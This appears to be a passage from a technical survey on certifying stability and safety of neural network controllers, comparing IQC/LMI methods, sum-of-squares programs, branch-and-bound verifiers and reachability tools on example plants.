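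The example has four states and two inputs. Two ReLU networks, each with two layers of ten neurons, approximate the functions e^u − 1 and u³/(1 + u²), which scale the plant's response. In simulation, the new controller performs better than an earlier gain-scheduled one, whose design accounts for the bilinear terms but ignores the two networks. The paper doesn't compare the certified set with the true region of attraction or with the set for a plant without these networks.

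The size of the certified set is also unclear. The paper reports a trace of 0.1959 for P and a state region of radius 0.08, but for an ellipsoid inside that region, the trace could be at most 4 × 0.08² = 0.0256. The figures would be compatible if 0.08 were the square of the radius. The guarantee applies to the plant model that contains the ReLU networks. An additional constraint would have to cover the difference between those networks and the functions they approximate.

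### Measurements that arrive at irregular times

A linear plant can also deviate from the standard model through its communication link. If the network receives a new state only now and then, it holds its last output in between. In the loop x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k), holding u = −0.5 tanh(x) for N steps gives

x(k+N) = 1.1^N x(k) − 5(1.1^N − 1) tanh(x(k)).

For N up to 4, |x| shrinks from one update to the next whenever it is below 4.9995, even if N varies. Lengthening the interval within this range does not shrink the region of attraction. With an update every fifth step, small deviations grow by a factor of about 1.44 between updates, so the equilibrium is unstable.

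Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, let the loop decide when to transmit. Let x be the deviation of the current state from equilibrium, x_q the last deviation sent to the network, and e = x − x_q. At regular checks, an event trigger computes

β = ε₁|x|² + ε₂|x_q|² − |e|²,

with a weight matrix in each square. It also keeps a running account s, which starts at zero and changes to (1 − μ)s + β at each check. The trigger sends the new state as soon as s + gβ is negative, which happens when the error e has become too large.

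If 1 − μ − 1/g ≥ 0, this rule keeps s nonnegative. Since each new value of s is at most the old value plus β, the running sum of β is also nonnegative. The trigger thus enforces a hard IQC with a static multiplier on the error. Ma and colleagues also use a dynamic hard IQC for the plant's uncertainty block, but they describe the neurons only by local sectors.

The function V only has to decrease from one check to the next, so it can rise temporarily in between. The proof adds a looped function H, which has the same value at both ends of each interval between checks. Its net change over the interval is zero, so the optimiser can choose its values in between to offset a rise in V without affecting the conclusion. The resulting condition depends linearly on the position within the interval, so one LMI for each end is enough. These LMIs include five extra copies of the plant's state, which for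 a pendulum means ten variables, few compared with the number of neurons.

The trigger's weight matrices are unknowns in the same semidefinite program, so the optimiser can choose them while enlarging the certified ellipsoid. A trigger that allows a larger error makes the decrease condition harder to satisfy, so fewer transmissions may mean a smaller region. The paper also gives a self-triggered version, which computes the next transmission time in advance and needs no monitoring between transmissions. It illustrates both on an inverted pendulum.

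### Plants with infinitely many states

The temperature profile along a rod cannot be described by a finite list of states. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues, 2025) splits an unstable reaction–diffusion process into modes, cosine-shaped profiles that grow or decay independently. A tanh network receives the amplitudes of the first few modes and sets the value at one end of the rod. In the example, two modes are unstable and the third decays quickly. The training procedure uses pointwise local sectors to certify a stability region for the retained modes, and a second test is meant to bound the effect of the control on the rest. Requiring a decay rate of 0.01 gave a larger region than requiring a rate of 5, but the run with 0.01 failed the second test. A run with the third mode added to the model and a required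 rate of 0.1 gave a large region and passed. The paper compares the network with the model predictive controller it imitates, but it does not compare the certified region with the true one.

The second test is flawed because it uses the sum of the squares of the coefficients with which the control drives the neglected modes. With control at the boundary, the coefficient of mode n has magnitude √2(n − ½)π, so the sum is infinite. However, the conclusion doesn't need this test. The network receives only the retained modes, so the neglected ones cannot influence them. If the retained modes and the control decay exponentially, so does the rest of the profile. The certificate for the retained modes is therefore sufficient as long as the sensors measure the amplitudes of those modes exactly. Real sensors would also pick up some of the neglected modes, whose effect on the loop would then need a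 bound.

### Staying close to a trusted loop

The "keep-close" approach, first published in 2022, bounds how far the network's loop can deviate from a reference loop with a controller that engineers already trust, rather than finding a region of attraction. In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023) start both loops from the same state, so their difference starts at zero wherever that state is. The method can also cover the tracking of a moving target, where there is no fixed equilibrium.

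Let y be the output of the uncertain loop with the network π, and ŷ the output of the reference loop with the controller π*. The two controllers' commands differ by

π(y) − π*(ŷ) = [π(y) − π(ŷ)] + [π(ŷ) − π*(ŷ)].

By the mean value theorem, the first bracket equals a matrix of partial derivatives of π, multiplied by y − ŷ. As in the certificates of Jin and Lavaei, bounds on those derivatives describe the bracket but lose information about the inside of the network. The second bracket is the training error, which Zenati and colleagues assume satisfies a hard IQC. They use another hard IQC for the plant's uncertainty block, and both may be dynamic.

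With z = y − ŷ, the LMI states that

dV/dt + |z|²/γ² + λrᵀMr < |y|² + |ŷ|²

whenever the signals are not all zero. Integrating it gives

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ √(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of a signal's energy. A second theorem bounds the largest deviation at any one time. Since y appears on both sides of the energy bound, the paper converts it into ‖y − ŷ‖ < 2γ/(1 − γ)·‖ŷ‖ for γ below 1. At γ = 0.1 this allows a deviation of 22% of the reference output. Inserting ‖y‖ ≤ ‖ŷ‖ + ‖y − ŷ‖ into the original bound and solving the quadratic inequality reduces that figure to 15%, with no change to the LMI.

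The result depends on a constraint on the training error that holds for every output the reference loop can produce. A small average error on the training data does not guarantee this, because the network may fit poorly at outputs missing from the data. Zenati and colleagues apply the method to a single-link robot arm and to the guidance of an Apollo lander. Uncertainty in the plant affects the result through γ, so a less accurate model increases the allowed deviation instead of shrinking the region. A network that improves on the reference controller also differs from it, so a large γ does not mean that the network controls the plant badly.

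## Network size, computing cost and other ways to verify the loop

The steering controller has only 64 neurons, yet its largest SDP took 35 minutes to solve. Many learned controllers have hundreds or thousands. The table extends Pauli and colleagues' counts for the steered vehicle to a 1,000-neuron network, keeping the same plant, saturation and uncertain actuator. The dynamic constraints store one step.

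| Constraints on the neurons | Unknowns, 64 neurons | Unknowns, 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Static, one weight per neuron | 98 | 1,034 |
| With causal Zames–Falb, diagonal | 2,754 | 510,534 |
| With acausal Zames–Falb, diagonal | 9,442 | 2,019,034 |
| With acausal Zames–Falb, full matrices | 21,538 | 5,016,034 |

The static problem grows in proportion to the network's size and remains manageable at 1,000 neurons. The dynamic problems grow with the square of that size, mainly because the Lyapunov function V has a coefficient for every pair of stored values. At each iteration, an interior-point solver typically sets up a dense system of linear equations with one row per unknown. The system's coefficients take up about 60 megabytes for 2,754 unknowns and two terabytes for 510,534. If computing times kept growing as they did between the two diagonal dynamic problems for 64 neurons, the causal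 test for 1,000 neurons would take more than seven months.

A longer filter also takes more computation for the same reason. With 64 neurons and an acausal filter that stores five steps, V has 647 variables and 209,628 coefficients, while the diagonal Zames–Falb multipliers add only 704 unknowns.

The number of layers does not affect the first three rows of the table, but it matters for full matrices that compare neurons only within a layer. For ten layers of 100 neurons, such matrices have 300,000 Zames–Falb unknowns instead of three million. However, depth can reduce accuracy, because interval propagation may widen the local bounds at every layer.

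### Sparse matrices and larger networks

In a feedforward network, each layer receives signals only from the layer before it. With static constraints, most entries of the SDP's main matrix are therefore zero, and the rest connect neighbouring layers like links in a chain. A matrix with this pattern is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller positive semidefinite blocks, one for each pair of neighbours. For example,

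[ 2, 1, 0 ; 1, 2, 1 ; 0, 1, 2 ] = [ 2, 1, 0 ; 1, a, 0 ; 0, 0, 0 ] + [ 0, 0, 0 ; 0, 2 − a, 1 ; 0, 1, 2 ],

and both parts are positive semidefinite for every a between 0.5 and 1.5. The solver can treat a as another unknown and test two blocks with two rows each instead of one matrix with three. Mathematicians call the patterns that always allow such a split chordal.

Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, split the LMI in DeepSDP, a method that bounds a network's outputs with quadratic constraints. They proved that the smaller LMIs are equivalent to the original one, so the split loses no accuracy, and a second split saved more time. Their test networks had learned the motion of a cart-pole, but they analysed the networks without a feedback loop. The example in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial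 optimization* (2021) also has no loop and is an image classifier with two layers of 64 neurons. According to *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019), a modular method based on quadratic constraints handled networks with roughly 5,000 neurons, again without a loop.

Feedback closes the chain of layers into a ring, because the plant's state feeds the first layer and depends on the last. A ring is not chordal, but including the plant's state in every block makes the pattern chordal again. Ten layers of 100 neurons and four plant states then give nine blocks of 204 rows instead of one matrix of 1,004. With two layers, as in the steering controller, the only block is the full matrix, so splitting does not reduce its size. Dynamic constraints remove the sparsity altogether, because V multiplies the stored values of each neuron by those of every other.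 One could set the coefficients of most of these products to zero, but a certificate may then no longer exist.

We can therefore infer little about closed loops from the figure of 5,000 neurons. Among the loops in the earlier sections, the largest network certified with dynamic constraints on its neurons has 64 neurons, the size that Yin and colleagues used in 2020, though larger certified networks may exist.

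First-order solvers can also save memory, because they avoid the large system of equations and instead repeatedly compute eigenvalues of the constraint matrices. They usually need far more iterations and return less accurate solutions. They could help with the static problem for thousands of neurons, but closed-loop IQC results that depend on them are hard to find. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) lists poor scaling relative to linear programs as the main drawback of SDPs, and sparsity has reduced this drawback but not removed it.

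### When a numerical solution is a proof

An SDP solver works with rounded numbers and stops when the remaining constraint violations are small, so its output does not by itself prove that a solution exists. For example, the delayed one-neuron loop is unstable at K = 1 + 10⁻⁹ because small oscillations grow, but the frequency condition with the multiplier 1 − 0.45/z fails by less than 10⁻⁹. A solver that tolerates violations of 10⁻⁸ could wrongly certify this loop as stable.

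The remedy is to check the solution separately from the search. One fixes the returned P and multipliers, confirms that the multipliers have the required signs, rebuilds the matrices from the network's weights and computes their eigenvalues. For a matrix with 200 rows whose largest eigenvalue is 10⁴, double-precision arithmetic causes errors of roughly 10⁻¹⁰. Yin and colleagues require a much larger margin, 10⁻⁶, so rounding errors won't make a solution with that margin fail the check. For a fully rigorous proof, one can round P and the multipliers to fractions and test definiteness in exact arithmetic, as Kharitenko did for one plant.

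This check confirms a certificate only for the matrices as written down. If the controller stores the weights with fewer digits, the certificate has to use those weights. A solver's report that no solution exists is even weaker evidence, because the solver can miss a valid certificate when the problem is badly scaled.

### Sum-of-squares programs

Sum-of-squares programs, which appeared earlier with the pendulum, allow V, the multipliers and the plant to be polynomials of higher degree. For a polynomial of degree 2d in the state and neuron outputs, the SDP generally needs a matrix with one row for each monomial of degree up to d. With four states, 64 neurons and a polynomial of degree four, the matrix has 2,415 rows.

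The degree of the polynomials can affect the size of the program more than the number of neurons does. Newton and Papachristodoulou proved global stability for an oscillator with a cubic spring and a controller with only two layers of two ReLU neurons. Their proof works in continuous time, where the condition multiplies the gradient of V by the plant's equation. In discrete time, one has to substitute the plant's equation into V itself, and the program became too large. With V of degree four and a cubic plant, the polynomial has degree six in continuous time and twelve in discrete time. For six variables, this raises the number of rows in the program's matrix from 84 to 924.

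A local analysis needs more than a solution to the SDP. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) gives an example in which the SDP for a restricted region has a solution that does not define a stability certificate. Certifying a region of attraction also requires a containment condition, as it did for the steered vehicle.

The method has worked for a controller that runs on hardware. In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate a robust model predictive controller for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum. They certified local stability and a region of attraction for the model. On the physical machine, the network balanced the pendulum and performed better than a standard linear controller, both at rest and when following a reference.

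### Learned Lyapunov functions

V can also be a neural network, trained until it decreases at all sampled states. A separate program then has to prove that V decreases between the samples.

Branch and bound, the method behind the largest pendulum regions mentioned earlier, does this box by box. For example, in the loop x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) − 0.5 tanh(x(k)), a positive state shrinks if 0.5 tanh(x) > 0.1x. On a box from a to b, the left side is at least 0.5 tanh(a) and the right side is at most 0.1b. For the box from 1 to 4.9, these bounds are 0.38 and 0.49, so the test is inconclusive. After a split at 2.95, the bounds are 0.38 and 0.295 on the lower half, and 0.497 and 0.49 on the upper half. Both halves pass, which proves the inequality for every x between 1 and 4.9.

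Neural network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN replace each nonlinear function on a box with linear upper and lower bounds and carry these through the whole computation, from the state to the change in V. Splitting the boxes tightens the bounds, whereas a sector constraint remains as loose as the interval on which it has to hold. However, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable needs ten intervals, two variables need 100 boxes and eight need 100 million.

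*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* reduces this number by including the bounds in the training objective. During training, the algorithm also splits the boxes that it cannot yet verify, and the final check starts from the resulting set of boxes. The table shows the results for four plants. The planar quadrotor is a drone that moves in a vertical plane. In its output-feedback version, the controller has to estimate the state, which adds estimation errors to the variables.

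| Plant | Variables | Boxes from training | Boxes visited in final check | Time of final check | Share of search box certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 68,686 | 12 | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3.8 million | 17,940 | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 29 million | 154 million | 49 s | 1% |
| Planar quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 20 million | 2.7 billion | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

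Some of the decline in the last column is due to geometry, since even the largest ellipsoid in an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6% of it, and the true regions are unknown. An earlier method, which trained only on individual counterexamples, took 1.1 hours for the six-variable quadrotor and certified a region one sixteenth as large. For the eight-variable case, it took 8.9 hours and certified a region less than one hundredth as large. The two methods also produce different controllers, as in the earlier pendulum comparison.

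*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) adds bounds on second and third derivatives, runs the splitting on graphics processors and allows for disturbances. It reports much shorter verification times on six plants, but also reports that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of states and that large networked systems may still be too large to verify.

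### Satisfiability solvers and the gap at the origin

A satisfiability solver searches for a state that violates the conditions on V. If it can exclude every box of states, no such state exists. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses the solver dReal this way. dReal computes an interval guaranteed to contain every value of a function on a box, and it keeps splitting the box until each piece is excluded or smaller than a tolerance. Any box still undecided counts as a violation, so the tolerance can cause a false alarm but not a false proof, unlike the tolerance of an SDP solver.

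Both kinds of splitting fail near the equilibrium, because V and its change are zero there. In the tanh example, a box from a to b passes only if b is less than 5 tanh(a), or about 5a for small a. Each box can therefore get at most about five times closer to zero than the one before it, so no finite number of boxes reaches zero.

Hu and colleagues treat a small ball around the origin separately. They linearise the loop there and solve a small SDP for a quadratic Lyapunov function. They then use the second derivatives to bound the linearisation error, which gives the largest radius the ball is permitted to have. For a controlled Lorenz system, the ball has radius 0.1 and the permitted radius is 0.83. For a magnetic levitation system, the ball has radius 0.04 and the permitted radius is 0.062. Both systems have three states and a controller with one layer of 80 tanh neurons.

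This last step is not rigorous as published, because Hu and colleagues take the largest second derivative from a dense set of samples, which can miss the true maximum. The levitation result fails if the true values are about 1.5 times the sampled ones, while the Lorenz result holds for true values up to eight times the sampled ones. The argument also uses the derivative bound slightly outside the ball from which they drew the samples. Computing the bound with interval arithmetic on a somewhat larger ball would fix both problems.

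*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) also combines a quadratic function near the equilibrium with a neural one farther out. The neural function approximates the solution of Zubov's equation, a differential equation whose exact solution describes the whole region of attraction. A solver verifies that trajectories starting in a level set of the neural function reach the quadratic region in finite time. In the paper's numerical examples, the certified regions are larger than those from sum-of-squares Lyapunov functions.

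### Reachability over a finite time

Some tasks, such as docking or changing lanes, last only a few seconds and may require avoiding an obstacle rather than settling at an equilibrium. Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes, step by step, a set that contains every possible later state. It needs no Lyapunov function and applies even to unstable loops, but its guarantees don't extend past the last step computed.

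Reach-SDP, which Haimin Hu and colleagues published in 2020, does this with the quadratic constraints used in the stability proofs. For a chosen direction in the state space, an SDP finds an upper bound on how far the state can go in that direction in one step. The bounds for several directions together enclose the next set of reachable states, and the procedure repeats from that enclosure. Newton and Papachristodoulou describe these bounds as tight, and add that a later method obtained tighter ones in much less time by dividing the initial set into parts.

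The enclosure itself introduces errors, which accumulate. If the loop rotates a square of states by 45° and the analysis encloses the result in an upright square, the enclosing square has twice the original area. After ten such steps, the computed area is 1,024 times the true one.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this error by treating several time steps as one long computation, so the bounds retain the relation between the initial and later states. Their tool, CLIPPER, can then split the initial states, the states at later steps and the inputs of individual neurons. They compared it with five other tools on benchmarks from a 2025 verification competition. The table gives the time in seconds for the eight tasks whose requirement holds. A dash means a tool found no proof or does not support the task.

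| Task | States / steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 / 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 | 111 |
| Oscillator with rotor | 4 / 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 | 984 |
| Unicycle | 4 / 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Attitude control | 6 / 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 / 30 | 865 | 265 | – | – | – | – |
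| Navigation 2 | 4 / 30 | 106 | 7.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 / 40 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 / 50 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

CORA describes the sets with shapes that can rotate with the motion, which probably explains its advantage on the unicycle and navigation tasks. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify translate the loop into linear programs with binary variables for the ReLU neurons, so they cannot handle other activation functions. The number of states alone does not predict how difficult a task is. CLIPPER failed on a docking task with four states but computed sets for a 12-state airplane over 20 steps in 14.6 seconds, although that airplane does not meet its requirement.

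Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous-time plants with Euler approximations, so the proofs apply to those approximations. Their comparison does not include an IQC method. A direct comparison with one would not be possible, because a region of attraction is a set of starting states from which the loop converges to an equilibrium, while a 50-step safety proof shows that the loop stays safe for 50 steps.

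### Adversarial training with an uncertain plant

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) compare an LMI test with branch and bound in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*. They use quadratic constraints only for the unknown part of the plant, and use α,β-CROWN to analyse the network, the sine and the saturation directly.

Their certificate requires the next state to remain in a level set V(x) ≤ ρ and V to rise by no more than the supply rate s(d, e) at that step. Both conditions must hold for every state x in the level set, every allowed disturbance d and every output w of the uncertainty block that satisfies its constraint. These conditions prove dissipativity on a bounded set. Branch and bound also needs a bounded box for w. If the constraint is |w| ≤ α|v|, one can write w = α·t·v, where t is a new variable between −1 and 1, and split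 t as an additional dimension.

The function V is a quadratic form xᵀPx multiplied by a factor that a neural network can vary within fixed limits, for example between 0.5 and 1.5. Training starts from a controller and a V produced by an LMI method. In every round, the algorithm tests random points and searches for counterexamples by moving points step by step in the direction that increases the violation. It then changes V and the controller to reduce the violations at these points. Another term in the objective rewards level sets that extend beyond the initial certified region. When the search finds no counterexample for several rounds, the algorithm simulates the loop from outside the current box and expands the box according to where the loop still converges. After training, α,β-CROWN searches for the largest ρ that it can verify.

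The plant is a pendulum with a torque limit of 0.75 Nm, slightly more than the 0.74 Nm needed to hold it horizontal. The controller has two states of its own and eight ReLU neurons, so V depends on four variables. In one experiment, a disturbance of up to 0.075 Nm acts on the motor torque, and the gain from disturbance to state must be at most 100. In the other, an unknown component changes the torque by up to 25%, and the loop must remain stable. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular velocity, in rad·rad/s, and the total time for training and verification.

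| Method | Area, disturbance | Time | Area, uncertain torque | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI test | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Retrained V, same controller | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Retrained V and controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

In the disturbance experiment, the final certified area is 78 times the area certified by the LMI test. Most of the gain comes from the verifier, which certifies 51 times the area for the same loop and the same V. Retraining V adds another 32%, and retraining the controller adds a further 16%. So the controller from the SDP-based synthesis was already good, and the LMI test had greatly underestimated it.

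The factor of 51 applies to this baseline, not to LMI methods in general. The baseline keeps P fixed at the matrix from the original synthesis, which ignored the torque limit, and searches only for the multipliers and the size of the level set. The conditions are also linear in P when a few scalar weights are held fixed, so the SDP could have searched for a better ellipsoid. The baseline also uses only static constraints. For a similar pendulum with more friction, the LMI of Zhang, Coulson and Xu certified an area of 1.76, although with linearised gravity and no disturbance.

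The areas in the uncertain-torque experiment are smaller partly because a motor that delivers only 75% of its torque can hold the pendulum at angles up to about 50° instead of at any angle. With the retrained V and controller in the disturbance experiment, a better verifier could increase the certified area by at most about 5%, from 12.5 to 13.1, because the counterexample search rules out anything larger. A larger region would require a different V or controller.

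A point counts towards these areas as certified if some initial state of the controller places it in the level set, so a controller that always starts at zero may have a smaller guaranteed region. The proof leaves out a ball of radius about 0.03 around the origin, and Junnarkar and colleagues do not describe a separate argument for it. They use sampling to find a box that should contain the level set and add a small margin, but this does not strictly guarantee that the box is large enough. The proof applies to an Euler approximation of the pendulum with steps of 0.01 s.

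### Unknown dynamics and the number of states

Junnarkar and colleagues name the extension from quadratic constraints to IQCs as future work. The extension matters for the steered vehicle, whose unknown actuator dynamics can store energy and release it later. Their output w may therefore be large at a moment when their input v is zero, since only the total energy of w is limited. The substitution w = α·t·v would exclude this behaviour.

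One possible route is to use the form of the IQC proofs, and require

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + λ(0.01|v|² − |w|²) < 0

for all w, away from the equilibrium. If λ is large enough, the term −λ|w|² makes the left side negative for all large w, which leaves only a bounded range to split. The summation argument for hard IQCs then keeps the state in the level set. A dynamic constraint would also add the state of its filter to V, and every filter variable is another dimension for branch and bound. An SDP copes with additional plant states much more easily. Zhang and Xu certified four uncertain carts with eight states in 0.32 seconds using static constraints, while the quadrotor with eight variables took 0.8 hours and billions of boxes. The carts are linear and the quadrotor is not, so the difference in time is only a rough guide.

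Branch and bound certifies more of what the network can do than IQCs do when the plant is a pendulum with a known model and two to four variables, and hours of computing time are available. If the plant has many states or unmodelled dynamics, IQCs provide a guarantee for all future time with a moderate amount of computation, as long as the network is small or static constraints are sufficient.
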